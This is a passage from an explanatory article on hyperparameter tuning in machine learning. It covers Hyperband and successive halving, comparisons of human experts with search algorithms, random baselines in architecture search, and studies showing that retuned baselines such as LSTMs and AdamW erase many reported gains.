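The saving depends on early scores being a good guide to final ones. Suppose one digit classifier, with a learning rate of 0.01, has an error of 5% after one epoch and eventually levels off at 2.5%. Another, with a learning rate of 0.0003, is still at 12% after one epoch but would reach 1.8% after 81. If 27 other configurations are below 12% at the first check, the search permanently drops the slower network. Researchers can't tell from the final result that this happened, because the search never trained the better network long enough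 to reach 1.8%.

Li and colleagues work out when configurations can be reliably compared before training ends. Suppose two configurations would finish with errors of 1.8% and 2.4%. Once each is less than 0.3 percentage points (half the gap between them) from its final error, their ranking matches the final one. Configurations that learn slowly or finish close together therefore need more epochs. Dropping the better of two nearly equal configurations does little harm, but it is a serious loss to drop one that learns slowly and would have finished far ahead.

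Jamieson and Talwalkar proved that successive halving finds the best configuration if the budget is large enough. The required budget depends on how many epochs each other configuration needs before it can safely be ranked below the best, summed over all of them. Suppose there are 80 others, of which 78 need one epoch and two need 81 each. The sum is 78 + 162 = 240 epochs. The theorem multiplies this by log₂ 81, rounded up to 7, which gives 1,680 epochs, apart from a constant factor. Training all 81 configurations for 81 epochs each would take 6,561. The theorem explains why the method can save so much training, but a researcher can't use it to set the budget, since nobody knows how many epochs each configuration needs until the networks have finished training.

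### Hyperband

Someone using successive halving has to decide when to make the first cut. If it comes too early, good configurations may not have pulled ahead yet. If it comes too late, the search wastes most of its budget on bad ones. Hyperband avoids the decision by running successive halving several times with different starting points, which Li and colleagues call brackets. With a maximum of 81 epochs, they use five:

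| Configurations at the start | Epochs before the first check | Configurations kept after each check | Cost in epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 | 27, 9, 3, 1 | 405 |
| 27 | 3 | 9, 3, 1 | 324 |
| 9 | 9 | 3, 1 | 243 |
| 6 | 27 | 2 | 324 |
| 5 | 81 | no early cuts | 405 |

The five brackets test 128 configurations for a total of 1,701 epochs, as much computation as 21 full runs. The bottom row is plain random search, which trains every configuration to the end and so doesn't discard those that improve slowly, but it tests only five. If 5% of the configurations in the search space improve slowly but end up excellent, the chance that the five include at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

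Li and colleagues tried each bracket separately on LeNet, a small image network, using the MNIST digits from the earlier examples. The bracket with 27 configurations did best on average over 70 repetitions. Full Hyperband came close and beat random search. A researcher couldn't have known in advance which bracket would do best. On two harder image datasets, it was the bracket that cut configurations earliest, by a wide margin.

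In those harder tests, Hyperband was more than 20 times faster than random search on three image datasets and more than ten times faster than standard Bayesian methods on two of them. On the third, photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian methods were competitive, and a version of SMAC with its own early stopping beat Hyperband. Hyperband's advantage over the standard Bayesian methods came partly from stopping early, since those methods trained every configuration in full.

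BOHB combines the two ideas by keeping Hyperband's schedule but using a TPE-style model to propose configurations instead of drawing them at random. In their talk, Jamieson and Talwalkar admit they were somewhat resistant to this at first because of the known problems with Bayesian optimization, but they accept that it works very well in practice. Another variant, ASHA, is for searches on many computers. In ordinary successive halving, every computer has to wait for the slowest run in a round. ASHA promotes a configuration as soon as it ranks high enough among those that have finished, and its developers have tested it with up to 500 computers at once.

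Researchers seldom have to program these methods themselves. Optuna, a free tuning library, offers TPE and Hyperband, and commercial services from Amazon and Microsoft also include automated tuning.

### What people still choose

Small decisions about the search space can strongly affect which values a search tries. If random search draws learning rates evenly between 0.0001 and 0.01, about 91% of the trials will use a learning rate above 0.001, compared with about half if it draws the exponent evenly. Bergstra and colleagues let TPE move beyond the initial range in their experiments, but it couldn't add a hyperparameter that was missing from the search space.

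People also choose the metric, which is the number that the search optimizes. For the digit classifier, validation error is an obvious choice, but unless the metric also includes network size, the search will select a network ten times larger for a tiny reduction in error. Some tasks have no good metric. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* cites a review of methods for detecting unusual data points without labelled examples, which found that none of the existing ways to score such models would be useful in practice.

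The budget affects which algorithm makes sense. Bergstra and colleagues started their Bayesian searches with 30 random trials to give the surrogate data to fit. With the same start and a budget of 40 trials, TPE would choose only ten configurations, and the search would be mostly random. Hyperband needs a maximum number of epochs per configuration. A low maximum gives quicker results, but if it is 27, the search can't identify a network that only overtakes the others at epoch 60.

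Finally, people set the search algorithms' own hyperparameters, called hyper-hyperparameters, such as γ for TPE and the share of configurations that Hyperband keeps. Li and colleagues report that Hyperband's results aren't very sensitive to that share. A Gaussian process needs an assumption about how smoothly scores change between configurations, and Sharma and colleagues warn that the search converges slowly without one. These settings can distort comparisons between search algorithms. Bergstra and colleagues say one possible explanation for why TPE beat the Gaussian process in their tests is that they may have set the Gaussian process's hyperparameters badly.

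## People and algorithms tuning the same model

Some of the researchers Mila asked believed they could tune a model better by hand than an algorithm could. Testing that belief requires giving people and an algorithm the same model, search space and tuning budget, which researchers have rarely done. The best-known studies instead compare an algorithm's result with an expert's published configuration, without counting the trials the expert ran to find it.

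### Algorithms against published results

In *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012) reported one of the first clear cases of an algorithm tuning a model better than an expert. The model was a three-layer image network that Alex Krizhevsky had carefully tuned for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Krizhevsky's settings gave a test error of 18%, which matched the best published result at the time. Snoek and his colleagues then used Bayesian optimization to search nine hyperparameters, including the learning rate, the number of epochs and four penalties on large weights. The best configuration they found had a test error of 14.98%.

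That configuration was very different from Krizhevsky's. The learning rate was a hundred times smaller, and the penalty on the second layer's weights was about a tenth of the penalty on the first layer's. Someone adjusting a working configuration a little at a time might never have tried this combination.

*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* credits the result from Snoek's team with sparking interest in Bayesian optimization for tuning. However, Li and colleagues, who developed Hyperband, couldn't reproduce it even with the team's hyperparameters. The best configuration Hyperband found for the same network had a test error of 17.0%, and another group's automated search had reached 17.2%. The original figure may still be right, since a small difference in code or training could explain the failure, but a lead of one percentage point over the expert is a safer estimate than three.

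In *Making a Science of Model Search*, Bergstra and colleagues gave TPE a much larger search space, with over 200 hyperparameters for an image classifier. Many of these existed only when others took certain values. On CIFAR-10 they compared TPE and random search with a classifier that two other researchers, Coates and Ng, had tuned by hand:

| Method | Configurations tried | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
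| Hand-tuning | Not counted | 79.1% ± 0.8 |
| TPE | 800 | 78.8% ± 0.8 |
| Random search | 2,000 | 76.6% ± 0.8 |

Hand-tuning and TPE effectively tied, and random search did worse despite having more than twice as many trials as TPE. The margins of error reflect the test set's limited size but not luck in the search. TPE needed about 24 hours on six graphics processors (GPUs) to find a configuration very similar to Coates and Ng's.

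People helped TPE in two ways, although Bergstra and colleagues describe their results as needing no manual intervention. They built the search space from earlier designs, including Coates and Ng's, and knew that it contained configurations as good as the best published ones, an assurance Coates and Ng did not have. They also chose TPE's own settings by hand, after watching how its searches progressed on a set of face photographs. They admit that this was "something of a departure from the spirit of this research".

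On that set of faces, TPE reached 84.5% test accuracy, and a random search of 2,000 trials reached 79.2%. But an earlier random search by other researchers had reached 84.1% with 15,000 trials in a similar space. TPE's main advantage in this case was needing far fewer trials.

### Tuning AlphaGo

DeepMind used Bayesian optimization while developing AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Optimization in AlphaGo*, report that the team first tried a grid search on one hyperparameter at a time. Testing each value took 1,000 games against a fixed opponent, or 6.7 hours on 400 GPUs, so testing five values for each of six hyperparameters would have taken more than eight days.

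With Bayesian optimization, the team played only 50 games per configuration. A win rate near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for 1,000 games. The surrogate can tolerate such noisy scores because it combines results from many similar configurations.

In two rounds of development before the match, the tuned program won 63.2% and 64.4% of its games against the same version with its earlier settings. The team also tuned a formula for dividing up thinking time, and the program using it won 66.5% of its games against one that spent 30 seconds on every move. The new settings were very different from those the team had found by hand. Some could not have been reached by changing only one or two hyperparameters at a time.

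One example involves how AlphaGo judged a position. It combined two estimates, one from a neural network and one from quickly playing out the rest of the game. The team wanted the mix to change as the game went on. Leaving out a term that turned out not to matter, their formula for the mix at move m was

r(m) = σ(σ⁻¹(r₀) + am)

where r₀ is the mix at the start of the game, a controls how it changes with each move, and σ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The best value of r₀ depended heavily on a, and attempts to tune them by hand failed.

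When Chen and colleagues plotted the search results, they noticed that the good combinations all gave nearly the same mix, about 0.48, around move 150. They rewrote the formula so that one hyperparameter set the mix at that move directly:

r(m) = σ(σ⁻¹(r₁₅₀) + a(m − 150))

The two hyperparameters no longer depended on each other, which made them easier to tune. The algorithm had produced the data, but people saw the pattern and changed the search space.

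Chen and colleagues conclude that hand-tuning couldn't have achieved these gains. That is plausible for the mixing formula, which they had tried tuning by hand. But the algorithm started from hand-tuned settings, so the win rates measure what further search added. They don't show how well the algorithm would have done without that earlier work, or what people could have done with the same number of extra games.

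### Thirty-one people tune one network

Human skill also varies, so the result of any such comparison depends on who does the hand-tuning. *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (Anand, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured this variation by asking 31 people to tune the same network for the same task, with up to 120 minutes each. Eight had no experience of deep learning, twelve had less than nine months, and the eleven "experts" had more than nine months.

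Participants tuned SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, to sort photographs into ten classes. Anand and colleagues told them the size of the dataset but not its name or the network's design, so nobody could look up good settings. Participants controlled 15 hyperparameters. They had to choose values for four, including the batch size (the number of images in each training step), while the other eleven, including the learning rate, started at common default values. They could watch the loss during training, stop a run early and see the validation accuracy of each finished run.

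Everyone used the same type of GPU and the same random seed during the search. Afterwards, Anand and colleagues trained each person's final configuration ten times with different seeds and measured its accuracy on 500 test images. The repeated runs make it unlikely that a lucky seed determined the ranking.

More experienced participants generally did better. The rank correlation between months of experience and final accuracy was 0.60, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Experts also needed fewer tries to reach 25% and 50% accuracy. Their results still differed by as much as 5 percentage points, or 25 of the 500 test images.

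The participants' notes suggest one reason for the difference. Most people with some experience left the optional settings at their defaults at first, and everyone who did so finished above 50%. Novices tended to change these settings straight away, and most often described their choices as guesses. The defaults reflect what worked for other people, so experienced participants benefited partly from knowing when to keep them.

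Anand and colleagues also trained the network with 320 random configurations, which had an average accuracy of 41.8%, compared with 55.9% for the participants' final choices. This doesn't mean that people beat random search, which tries many configurations and keeps the best. The 41.8% is the average result of trying a single random configuration, which *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) calls random sampling and distinguishes from random search.

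The participants tried 463 configurations in total, or about 15 each. The best of 15 random configurations would, on average, beat 15/16 (about 94%) of the search space. A fair test would compare each participant's best configuration with the best one found by random search in the same 120 minutes, but the study didn't include random search or any other search algorithm.

The study covers one network, one dataset and 31 people, and Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other tasks. They suggest that programming experience might predict success better than months of deep learning experience. Someone with ten months of experience counts as an expert in the study, although many people who tune models for published papers have years. The correlation is good evidence that skill mattered on this task, but the 5-point range is only a rough guide to how much it matters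 elsewhere.

### Experiments with equal numbers of trials

*BO-Muse* (2023) describes a smaller experiment that did include an algorithm. Four postdoctoral researchers and four postgraduate students tuned two simple classifiers, each with two hyperparameters. Half worked alone, and half worked with a Bayesian optimization program that also proposed configurations. Every participant had three random starting points and 30 further rounds. On average, the people working with the program found better configurations for both classifiers.

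Each group had four people, so one unusually good or bad tuner could have caused much of the difference. Tuning two hyperparameters is also easy for a person because the whole search space fits on a plot, and participants chose configurations by clicking on such a plot.

The best-designed comparison comes from chemistry. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025) recounts an experiment in which 50 expert chemists and 50 runs of Bayesian optimization each had 100 steps to find the conditions that gave the highest yield from a reaction. Within the first 50 steps, the algorithm found the best conditions in the data, which none of the chemists found. Averaging over many people and runs reduced the influence of luck. The search had ten dimensions, more than a person can easily picture. The result may carry over to neural networks with many interacting hyperparameters, but chemists' knowledge of a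 reaction may be more useful, or less useful, than a researcher's knowledge of a network.

### Architecture search and its random baselines

Choosing a network's structure is harder to automate than choosing a learning rate, because the number of possible designs is enormous. In neural architecture search, an algorithm chooses the operations in a network and how to connect them. Some early methods used thousands of GPU-days, and later ones, such as ENAS and DARTS, reduced this to a few. The ENAS and DARTS papers compared their methods with random search, but tried very few random architectures. The ENAS paper tried one, and the DARTS paper tried 8 on a language task and 24 on CIFAR-10.

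Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, gave random search a budget similar to that of DARTS. One version used ASHA to stop poor networks early. Another used weight sharing, the technique that makes DARTS and ENAS cheap. It trains one large network that contains all the candidates, so that scoring a candidate takes less than a minute instead of the four GPU-hours needed to train it in full. On CIFAR-10, these were the results:

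| Method | Average test error | Search cost in GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS team's random search, 24 architectures | 3.29% | 4 |
| Random search with ASHA, over 700 architectures | 3.03% | 9 |
| Random search with weight sharing | 2.85% | 9.7 |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 10 |

DARTS's lead over random search shrank from half a percentage point to about a tenth. Five more runs of random search with weight sharing brought its average to 2.92%. On the language task, random search with weight sharing beat the published DARTS result in one run and lost to it in another, and a human-designed network did better than both methods.

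These random baselines also relied on hand-tuning. Li and Talwalkar adjusted the settings for weight sharing in several steps, which lowered the average CIFAR-10 error of the selected networks from 3.45% to 3.03% in preliminary tests. They started from the settings used for DARTS, and it was unclear how much tuning had gone into those.

Random search can perform well if nearly every architecture in the search space is good. *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard* (Yang, Esperança and Carlucci, 2019) trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy averaged 97.03% and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. An algorithm searching this space can gain only about half a percentage point over an average random draw.

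"NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard" tested eight architecture search methods on five image datasets, comparing each with the average random architecture from its own search space. The search method did worse in 13 of the 40 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, searching improved accuracy by at most 0.69 percentage points, whereas changes to training, such as altering the training images or training for longer, made a difference of more than 3 points. Even replacing the available operations with a deliberately poor selection lowered accuracy by only 0.18 points. Most of the performance came from the overall layout and training procedure, which people had designed.

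A narrow search space, however, leaves a good algorithm little room to outperform random search. Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, tested larger spaces on ImageNet, a much bigger photograph collection. They searched for networks that would run at a set speed on a phone, and held random search to the same target. Their algorithm, TuNAS, uses weight sharing and learns which choices tend to produce good networks.

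| Search space | Possible architectures | TuNAS | Best of 50 random architectures | Earlier reference network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxylessNAS | About 10²¹ | 76.3% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Enlarged ProxylessNAS | About 10²⁸ | 76.4% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| Similar to MobileNetV3 | About 10⁴³ | 76.6% | 74.6% | 76.5% |

TuNAS's lead over random search grew from 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points as the search spaces got larger. Random search had more compute, since one TuNAS search takes about as much as training 15 to 30 random architectures. The best of 250 random architectures from the largest space reached 74.9% accuracy. *NASTransfer* (2020) found a similar difference between datasets. Training tricks mattered a great deal on small datasets, while on ImageNet they mattered less and the choice of search method mattered more.

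But TuNAS only narrowly beat the reference networks, and Bender and colleagues had built the search spaces around known good designs. The reference network for the first two spaces had come from an earlier automated search. The experiment shows that a good algorithm can beat random search in a large space, but it gives little evidence about whether the algorithm can beat people.

White, Safari and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Architecture Search*, write that architecture search has already surpassed the best human designs on many tasks. *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), however, says random search often matches or beats more structured methods on a fixed budget. Both can be true, because in a well-designed search space even random search may find a better network than the best one designed by hand.

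A language model can now design the search space too. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) had one design a network and a search space around it, then ran a conventional search. They beat the published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks.

### Counting human hours and experience

Whether a person or an algorithm does better can depend on whether the budget is measured in trials or in hours. Suppose a trial of the digit classifier takes two minutes, and a person spends five minutes studying the curves before choosing the next configuration. The person needs 280 minutes for 40 trials, and an algorithm on the same computer could run 140 trials in that time. Giving each of them 40 trials would fairly test which chooses configurations better, but someone who needs a good model by the end of the day should compare the person's 40 trials with the algorithm's 140. The five minutes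 would hardly matter if each trial took a day.

Automated search also takes human time, because someone has to write the search space and get the software running. This setup can take more time than it saves if the researcher tunes only one small model, but that time matters less when the same setup serves many models. Yang and colleagues found no report of the time spent tuning any of the architecture search methods they examined.

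Prior knowledge is harder to count. An experienced researcher draws on hundreds of earlier trials with other models when tuning by hand or choosing an algorithm's search space. Hiding the dataset and network, as Anand and colleagues did, removes knowledge of the particular task but not general experience. Bergstra and colleagues point out that people can't tune a second method as if they had never tuned the first, whereas researchers can restart an algorithm with no memory of earlier searches.

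Bergstra and colleagues consider asking how good a model is on a dataset "ill-posed". They would ask instead how good a configuration a particular search procedure typically finds in a given time. People who tune by hand can be evaluated the same way, but the test needs several of them, because one expert may do 5 points better than another.

By that standard, the chemistry experiment is a fair comparison between people and an algorithm, and Li and Talwalkar's is a reasonably fair one between search algorithms. The CIFAR-10 and AlphaGo results show that an algorithm, given enough extra computation, can match or improve on settings that experts have already found. That matters in practice, but it doesn't show that the algorithm makes better use of each trial. Nobody appears to have given a group of experienced researchers and a modern search algorithm the same large neural network, with equal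 budgets and a search space new to both.

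## Whether a reported gain comes from the method or from the tuning

A typical machine learning paper introduces a method and includes a table in which it scores higher than the baselines. The authors want readers to conclude that the method caused the gain. That conclusion depends on three premises:

1. The new method scored higher than the baseline.
2. The researchers tuned both methods equally well.
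3. Nothing else differed between the two.

If all three premises are true, and the difference is too large to be measurement noise, the method caused the gain. But the table is evidence only for the first premise. Papers often contain little about the second, and the third covers so many details of code, data and hardware that no paper could list them all.

### Comparing a method with itself

Suppose a researcher compares a method with an exact copy of it under a new name. The scores of its configurations follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The researcher tries 5 configurations of the original and 100 of the copy, then reports the best score for each. On average, the best score depends on the number of configurations like this:

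| Configurations tried | Best score, in points above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

The copy appears to be about 1.3 points better, although there is nothing new in it. It would win with a probability of 100/105, or 95%, because each of the 105 configurations is equally likely to be the best and 100 of them belong to the copy.

Training both winners again with new seeds wouldn't reveal the mistake of crediting the method, because the copy's winning configuration really is better than the original's. Even a new method that was one point worse than the baseline in every configuration would come out about 0.3 points ahead.

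A spread of one point is modest compared with that of the random configurations Anand and colleagues trained, whose accuracy had a standard deviation of 24 points. But real scores have a ceiling, so extra trials usually help less than the normal curve predicts once a method is close to its best.

Researchers can tune a new method more than its baseline without meaning to. They run the new method dozens of times while developing it, adjusting the settings as they go, and may run the baseline only a few times at the end. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, call this extra tuning "nearly unavoidable during model development".

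Equal tuning is also hard to define. *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019) describes a careful attempt, in which the same automated tuner chose settings for a new network and its baseline. But the new network had two more hyperparameters. With the same number of trials, the tuner would cover its larger search space more thinly, and with more trials, the new network would get the advantage shown in the table above.

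### Retuning the old methods

Several research groups have tested the second premise by repeating published comparisons with properly tuned baselines. Melis and colleagues did this for language models, which predict the next word of a text. Their baseline was the LSTM, a network design from 1997. They compared it with two newer designs, the recurrent highway network and a network called NAS that an automated architecture search had found.

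They tuned all three with Google Vizier, a Bayesian optimization service, and gave them the same number of weights. The results below are for Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. A perplexity of 60 is like choosing among 60 equally likely words.

| Network | Earlier published perplexity | Perplexity after retuning |
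|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

After tuning, the LSTM went from last place to first. The newer designs improved less, probably because their inventors had already tuned them well. The LSTM's lead was too large to be chance, since Melis and colleagues estimated that a perplexity gap of 1.0 was reliable in their set-up. Another group working at the same time reached a perplexity of 57.3 with an LSTM of similar size.

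Tuning may not account for all of the LSTM's improvement, because Melis and colleagues also credit careful choices in how they specified the models. They had a cleaner test of tuning on a second collection of text, Wikitext-2, where earlier researchers had often reused settings from Penn Treebank. A one-layer LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 with such reused settings and 65.9 when Melis and colleagues tuned it on Wikitext-2 itself. The highway network and NAS, also tuned on Wikitext-2, scored 75.6 and 69.8, so the tuned LSTM ranked first of the three but would have ranked last with the reused settings.

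Few researchers have the resources to check a baseline this thoroughly. Melis and colleagues needed about 1,500 trials for one of their LSTMs, and they admit that their set-up may have favoured LSTMs. On a third dataset, where they trained each model for only 14 epochs, the LSTM and the highway network tied, and neither beat the best published result.

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, made a similar comparison for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They tested seven of the many proposed variants, which had different loss functions, on four image datasets, using nearly the same architecture throughout. They tried 100 random configurations of each variant on each dataset, then trained the best one 50 more times with different seeds.

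"Are GANs Created Equal?" compares variants of the generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of model that generates images. It concludes that most variants can reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that none consistently beat one of the two original versions from 2014. The scores measure how far the statistics of the generated images are from those of real images, so lower is better. The paper's own figures are less clear-cut than its conclusion. A newer variant called WGAN had a better average score than that original on all four datasets, although on handwritten digits the scores were 6.7 and 6.8. On photographs of celebrities, the variants' averages ranged from 30.0 to 65.6.

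The loss function mattered on some datasets, but the ranking of variants changed between datasets, and a worse variant could beat a better one if it had a larger tuning budget. If a paper reports only the best score on one dataset, its gain could come from the choice of dataset or from more tuning.

In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) searched the proceedings of six leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 for papers that proposed neural networks for recommending items such as products and films. They found 26 and could rerun the experiments in 12. They then tuned older methods for the same tasks, using a Bayesian search of 50 configurations for each method. One of the older methods simply recommends items that people with similar histories liked.

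Simple methods of this kind beat the neural network in 8 of the 12 cases. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues added linear models and other older machine learning methods, only one neural network was clearly better than the baselines, and on only one dataset.

The older methods may have had an advantage in this study. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues ran a new hyperparameter search for them, but kept the settings the inventors had reported for all but one of the neural networks. They consider this appropriate because they used the same data and evaluation procedures as the original papers. They also compared the neural networks with up to 13 baselines, so a network could lose to whichever baseline best suited the dataset. That is a fair test of a claim to beat all existing methods, but it doesn't show that any particular old method is better than the neural networks.

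### Copied scores and changed networks

In metric learning, a network learns to place similar images close together, so that a search using a photograph of a car finds others of the same model. The standard baseline is the contrastive loss of 2006, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes images of different classes apart. Papers on newer losses often reported more than double the accuracy of this baseline.

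*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper. For one old method, that paper's code compared only N/2 pairs of images in a batch of N, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. For another, the triplet loss, it set an important hyperparameter to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of running the old methods themselves, so a single badly tuned experiment could make many new methods look good.

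Musgrave and colleagues retested 14 methods with the same network and the same image processing. They tuned each method's own hyperparameters with 50 rounds of Bayesian optimization, then trained the best configuration ten times. The scores below are the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class:

| Dataset | Before metric learning | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best newer method |
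|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1 | 68.1 | 67.7 |
| Cars | 46.9 | 81.8 | 85.5 |
| Online products | 50.7 | 73.1 | 76.2 |

The newer methods still led by only 3 or 4 points on two datasets, and each figure in the last column is the best of 12 methods. On the bird dataset, the 2006 method beat all the newer ones.

The third premise was often false in the original comparisons too. One widely cited 2017 paper claimed large gains using the ResNet50 network, while its competitors used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scored 48.7% on the bird dataset and GoogleNet scored 41.1%. A 2019 paper left out a training detail that, according to a comment in its code, added 2 points on the same dataset.

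In most of the papers, the researchers had no validation set and chose hyperparameters by test score, which favours whichever method they tuned for longer.

Identical settings can favour one method over another. Musgrave and colleagues fixed the batch size at 32 for every method, and one called FastAP came near the bottom. With a batch size of 256, it did about as well as the others on the bird dataset.

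### Speedups over AdamW

Much of the recent argument about tuning concerns optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into changes to the weights. The usual choice for language models is AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Researchers have proposed many replacements and often report that these train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) started with a set of hyperparameters from OpenAI's GPT-3 that several of these papers had used as a baseline. For a model with 100 million weights, changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of the claimed improvements.

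They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers. For three model sizes and several amounts of training data, they started with coordinate descent, Bengio's one-at-a-time method, and kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, until no single change did so. For larger experiments, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had shifted. They then fitted formulas to the best values to predict good settings for a model with 1.2 billion weights.

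They measured speed by the amount of text an optimizer needed to reach a given loss. If AdamW needs 13 billion words to match what another optimizer achieves with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3. The results were much lower than most of the claims:

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Speedup on models with up to 520 million weights | Speedup at 1.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | About 1.3 | About 1.1 |
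| Soap | 1.4 | About 1.3 | About 1.1 |
| Mars | 2 | Less than 1.2 on average | Not tested |
| Sophia | 2 | None of any significance | Not tested |

No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW in the main results. The speedup claimed for Soap was the closest to the measured one, and Soap's inventors were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately. At 1.2 billion weights, the remaining speedup no longer improved performance on other tasks. Across ten language tests, the model trained with AdamW averaged 67.2% and the one trained with Muon 67.0%.

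Wen and colleagues also explain why giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair. The best value for weight decay, which controls how much the weights shrink at each step, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion. A researcher who used 0.1 for both would be comparing a tuned AdamW with an untuned Lion. Small errors could also change the ranking. Doubling Soap's learning rate from its best value removed its advantage over Mars.

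Sophia's case shows that tuning the baseline may not be enough. Its inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would have been with full shuffling. Both optimizers used the same data, so the problem was easy to miss.

The results of a careful benchmark can still depend on its set-up. Wen and colleagues found that Muon beat Mars, while Semenov and colleagues, working at the same time, found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to batch size, since Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used much smaller batches, which suit Mars. Both rankings may be right for the conditions each group tested.

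*Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) later found a similar pattern for diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. It benchmarked optimizers on four tasks, using models with 17 to 137 million weights. On two tasks, no other optimizer beat AdamW once AdamW was equally well tuned. On a third, three optimizers beat it by at most 0.006 in perplexity. On the fourth, a language task, Muon and a variant of Mars beat it by six to seven points, the only substantial gain.

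*Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine things to tune in a strong AdamW baseline, including the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and numerical precision. It also warns against the opposite error of running a new optimizer with AdamW's settings and concluding that it doesn't work. Few papers would report such a failure, so nobody knows how many good methods researchers have abandoned because of bad tuning.

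### Why baselines get less tuning

Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, list "failure to identify the sources of empirical gains" as one of four common faults in the field's papers. They think peer review contributes to this fault because reviewers value technical novelty. An author whose gain came from careful tuning has a reason to credit it to a new architecture. They use the LSTM study as their example and suggest that the field might have learned more from the tuning details than from the new designs.

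Papers often introduce several changes at once, which makes the source of a gain harder to find. Researchers usually address this with an ablation study, removing one change at a time and measuring the score again. Suppose someone adds a new layer to the digit classifier, changes the learning rate and gains 2 points. If removing the layer lowers the score by only 0.1 points, most of the gain came from something else. But the researcher should retune the network after removing the layer, because the old settings may suit only the version with the layer.

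If a paper credits a gain to the wrong cause, other researchers may spend years improving something that never helped. Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that an ablation can be too expensive, and that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. They include their own papers among those at fault. They refer readers to D. Sculley and colleagues, who argue that experimental standards haven't kept pace with the flow of new results and that this has sometimes slowed progress.

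These are opinions supported by examples, and they don't show how common the problem is. Researchers who retune baselines also tend to choose fields where they already suspect something is wrong. The recommender study comes closest to a proper sample because Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched conference proceedings systematically, but it covers only one kind of model and only the 12 papers they could rerun.

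Anand and colleagues recommend tuning the baseline with as much effort as the new method and reporting the baseline's settings. The experts in their experiment were separated by 5 points, so a gain smaller than that could come from having a more skilled person do the tuning. Equal effort is hard to enforce because authors benefit when their own method wins and seldom gain anything from a stronger baseline.

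### Gains that survive, and methods that are easier to tune

The retuning studies still found gains from some new methods. After careful tuning, Muon and Soap were about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW on small models, a worthwhile saving of about a quarter of the training text. At least one major developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, used a version of Muon to train its large model Kimi K2.

Controlling the size of the weights more directly may also stop the advantage from shrinking as models grow. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, suspected that the advantage shrank because of weight decay, which controls that size only indirectly. Their method, Hyperball, fixes the overall size of each weight matrix and of each update, so an optimizer can change the direction of a matrix but not its size. In a model with 1.2 billion weights,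 ordinary Muon was about 10% faster than AdamW, while Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster.

This suggests that the gain at 1.2 billion weights was small partly because of how researchers were using Muon. The evidence is weaker for larger models. With 8 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball had a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW, but the researchers chose the hyperparameters for both runs by hand. They were also testing their own method, so an independent group would need to retune AdamW to check the result.

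A method that is easier to tune than the baseline can be useful even if its best score is no higher. Lucic and colleagues gave every GAN variant the same number of trials, which favours those with fewer hyperparameters. They consider this fair because people who use the models also find variants with more hyperparameters harder to tune.

In *Muon*, the optimizer's documentation, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) say that someone replacing a well-tuned AdamW should need to tune only Muon's learning rate. The 2025 benchmark by Wen and colleagues partly supports this. They found that when the model or the amount of data changed, Muon needed a new value only for its learning rate, while AdamW needed new values for its learning rate, weight decay, batch size and the number of steps over which the learning rate rises at the start. However, they also got better results from Muon by tuning a separate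 learning rate for the layers that represent words.

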